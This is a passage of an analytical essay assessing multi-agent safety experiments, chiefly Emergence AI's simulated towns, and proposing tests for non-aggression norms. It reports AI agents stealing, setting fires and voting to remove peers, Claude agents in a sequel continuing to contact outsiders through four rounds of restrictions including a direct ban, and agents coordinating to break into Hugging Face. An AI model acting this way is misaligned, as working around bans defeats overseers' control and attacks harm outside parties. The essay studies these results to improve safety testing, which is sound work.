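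Emergence AI ran each town several times but published the figures for only one run of each. It says that the numbers varied but the overall character of each town stayed the same. If so, the contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns is probably real, since chance is unlikely to produce a gap like the one between 0 and 683 repeatedly. The company doesn't say how many runs it did or how much they varied, so the smaller differences between towns are weak evidence. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warned of "overinterpreting single runs". He said that such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain what happens in them.

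### Did Claude agents learn to attack?

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company concludes that safety is a property of the whole population of agents, not just of an individual model.

The paper shows that this claim rests on little behaviour. Of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, Lovely committed no violations and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions. All three were against Flora, a Gemini agent that had twice burned down Kade's home and the town library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role as Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions.

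These three acts were part of one quarrel, so the evidence is a single episode. Two of the twelve Claude agents across both towns lived in the mixed town. If living there made no difference and each agent was equally likely to be involved in such an episode, the chance that it would involve one of those two was one in six.

More importantly, nobody burned down a Claude agent's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell whether Kade picked up new norms from violent neighbours, as the company suggests, or whether Claude agents were always ready to retaliate and had no cause to there. An invasion test could distinguish the two. A designer would put a single arsonist into a town of nine Claude agents. If the Claude agents robbed only the arsonist, that would be retaliation. If they began to rob one another, or kept robbing after the arsonist had gone, the violence would have spread.

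Retaliation may be consistent with the norm. A rule that lets owners recover stolen goods might also let an agent take compensation from someone who burned down its home, although the town's rules made no such exception. In the crime count, Kade's thefts are counted the same way as those of an unprovoked robber.

The change among Grok agents was much larger. Violations fell from 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of more peaceful neighbours, which may be right, but the Grok agents' roles changed too. The paper describes fights among three agents in the first hours of the Grok town, and in the mixed town Gemini ran two of those roles, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. Grok agents also had fewer other Grok agents to fight, which may have limited the retaliation that escalated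 those early fights. Giving each model every role in turn, across several mixed towns, would separate these explanations.

### The company, the models and the sequel

Emergence AI helps small businesses build applications with AI, according to Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. The company argues at the end of its report that autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning outer layers of software with mathematically proven limits. A company that builds agent systems benefits from the attention that dramatic results attract, and has a reason to emphasise that models can't be trusted on their own. These incentives are a reason to check the results, but not to dismiss them. The company says that its findings are examples and not causal claims, and its researchers say they have released the prompts and logs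 so that others can count the crimes again.

Better models were already available when the towns ran in spring 2026. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and they warn that the leading models might behave differently. The crime counts are therefore poor evidence about the models a designer would use now.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment by early October 2026. Emergence AI has run a sequel with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that it began on 29 June with eight towns of ten agents each. The researchers also staged attacks from outside, including fraudulent messages, a false notice that lawmakers planned to shut the towns down, and a tool for reading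 other agents' private diaries. Agents again stole from each other and set fire to a building. Because the sequel changed both the models and the events, it can't confirm the earlier counts.

The sequel gives a reason for caution about the Claude town's clean record. Inc. Russia reports that the Claude agents in the sequel set out to contact people outside the simulation and continued through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. Contacting people is not aggression, and this was a newer model. But a model that obeys a ban on theft for two weeks may still work around a different ban once its agents share a goal that conflicts with it. A designer should test the non-aggression norm with agents that have a strong shared reason to break it.

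### Peace from incapacity

The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes because its agents did very little and died early. They cast no votes, and at least three used only about a fifth of the available tools. The town lasted just seven days (Fortune, 2026). The agents could attack, since they committed two crimes in their own town and five in the mixed one.

Crime in the mixed town may have stopped rising for a similar reason. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the population may have developed some restraint of its own, but according to the company's report, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, had committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. If a town loses its most violent agents, the total will level off even when the survivors behave as before. Dividing each day's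 attacks by the number of living agents, and following each agent separately, would show whether the survivors had changed.

Learning agents can also be peaceful because they are unskilled. The orchard agents of Perolat and colleagues, for example, would have looked safe in a test that ended after 900 episodes. Testers can check for this by rewarding agents for attacking in a separate copy of the environment. If the agents succeed in only 2 of 100 attempts, a lack of attacks in the normal environment is weak evidence of what they will do once they have learned to aim.

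### Peace through submission

When the same agents meet repeatedly, fights can stop because the weaker party in each pair always gives way. Biologists call the resulting order a dominance hierarchy, or pecking order. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple learning agents can form one without being told to.

The researchers trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and played a version of the Hawk-Dove game, in which each agent could attack or yield. Each agent knew only which agent it was facing. If one attacked and the other yielded, the attacker earned 5 and its victim lost 2. If both yielded, neither earned anything, and if both attacked, each lost 10.

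Over time, one agent in each pair learned to attack and the other to yield. The agents in a population started out alike, so their final ranks depended largely on chance, and the 300 populations settled on 248 different orders. The roles in each pair probably came from a small early difference. If agent A happens to attack B slightly more often than B attacks A, B more often loses 10 when it attacks back. B therefore learns to yield to A, which makes attacking B more profitable for A.

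With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, six agents in a strict order would earn the following on average:

| Rank | Agents it robs | Agents it yields to | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

One agent robs another in every meeting, but nobody is ever injured and the group's average payoff is 2, as high as if everyone shared. A designer who looked only at injuries or at the average payoff would conclude that the non-aggression norm works perfectly.

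This order can pass some of the tests described above. Suppose the agent in fourth place becomes an invader that always attacks. It still earns 4 from each of the two agents below it but now loses 3 on average against each of the three above it. Its payoff falls from 1.6 to −0.2, so the invasion fails and the order holds without outside enforcement. Newcomers learn the order too. Rachum and colleagues placed two experienced agents among four untrained ones. In the median case, the four newcomers reproduced 80 per cent of the relationships that had held among their predecessors, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

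A designer can look for dominance by recording how much each agent gets. If two agents share or take turns, each should end up with about half of what they contest. If each contest were a coin toss, the same agent would win ten in a row only 0.2 per cent of the time, so a designer who sees such streaks in many pairs can be fairly sure that some agents dominate others. But an agent could also win every time because it always finds the food first, so the designer should check who arrived first.

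Hiding the agents' identities is another way to test whether they follow a general rule or a pecking order. When Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identity with a random number in a growing share of episodes, the difference in aggressiveness within pairs shrank. Agents that share because of a general rule should keep sharing with a partner they can't recognise, whereas agents in a pecking order no longer know when to yield, so they should fight more often.

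### Peace inside the group, attacks on outsiders

A norm may also hold completely among the agents it covers while they attack everyone else. Suppose half the robots in a building come from one manufacturer and can recognise each other. They share with each other and rob the other robots, which always yield. If the prize in each meeting is worth 4, each member of the group earns 2 from other members and 4 from outsiders, for an average of 3. The outsiders earn 2 from each other and nothing from the group, for an average of 1. Half of all meetings are robberies, but a test that records only meetings between members would miss all of them.

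Peace inside a group can make its attacks on outsiders more effective, because members don't have to guard against each other and can work together. Peace pacts in Diplomacy similarly freed players to attack elsewhere. The outsiders may also be people or companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated in July while breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

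A designer can detect this kind of aggression only if the test environment contains outsiders with something worth taking. These could be robots of another make, simulated customers, or a decoy computer system that belongs to nobody in the group. The designer should count attacks on outsiders separately, because averaging them with many peaceful meetings between members would hide them. The count is also worth repeating after any change that improves cooperation within the group, because agents that have learned to share information and divide up work can use the same skills against outsiders.
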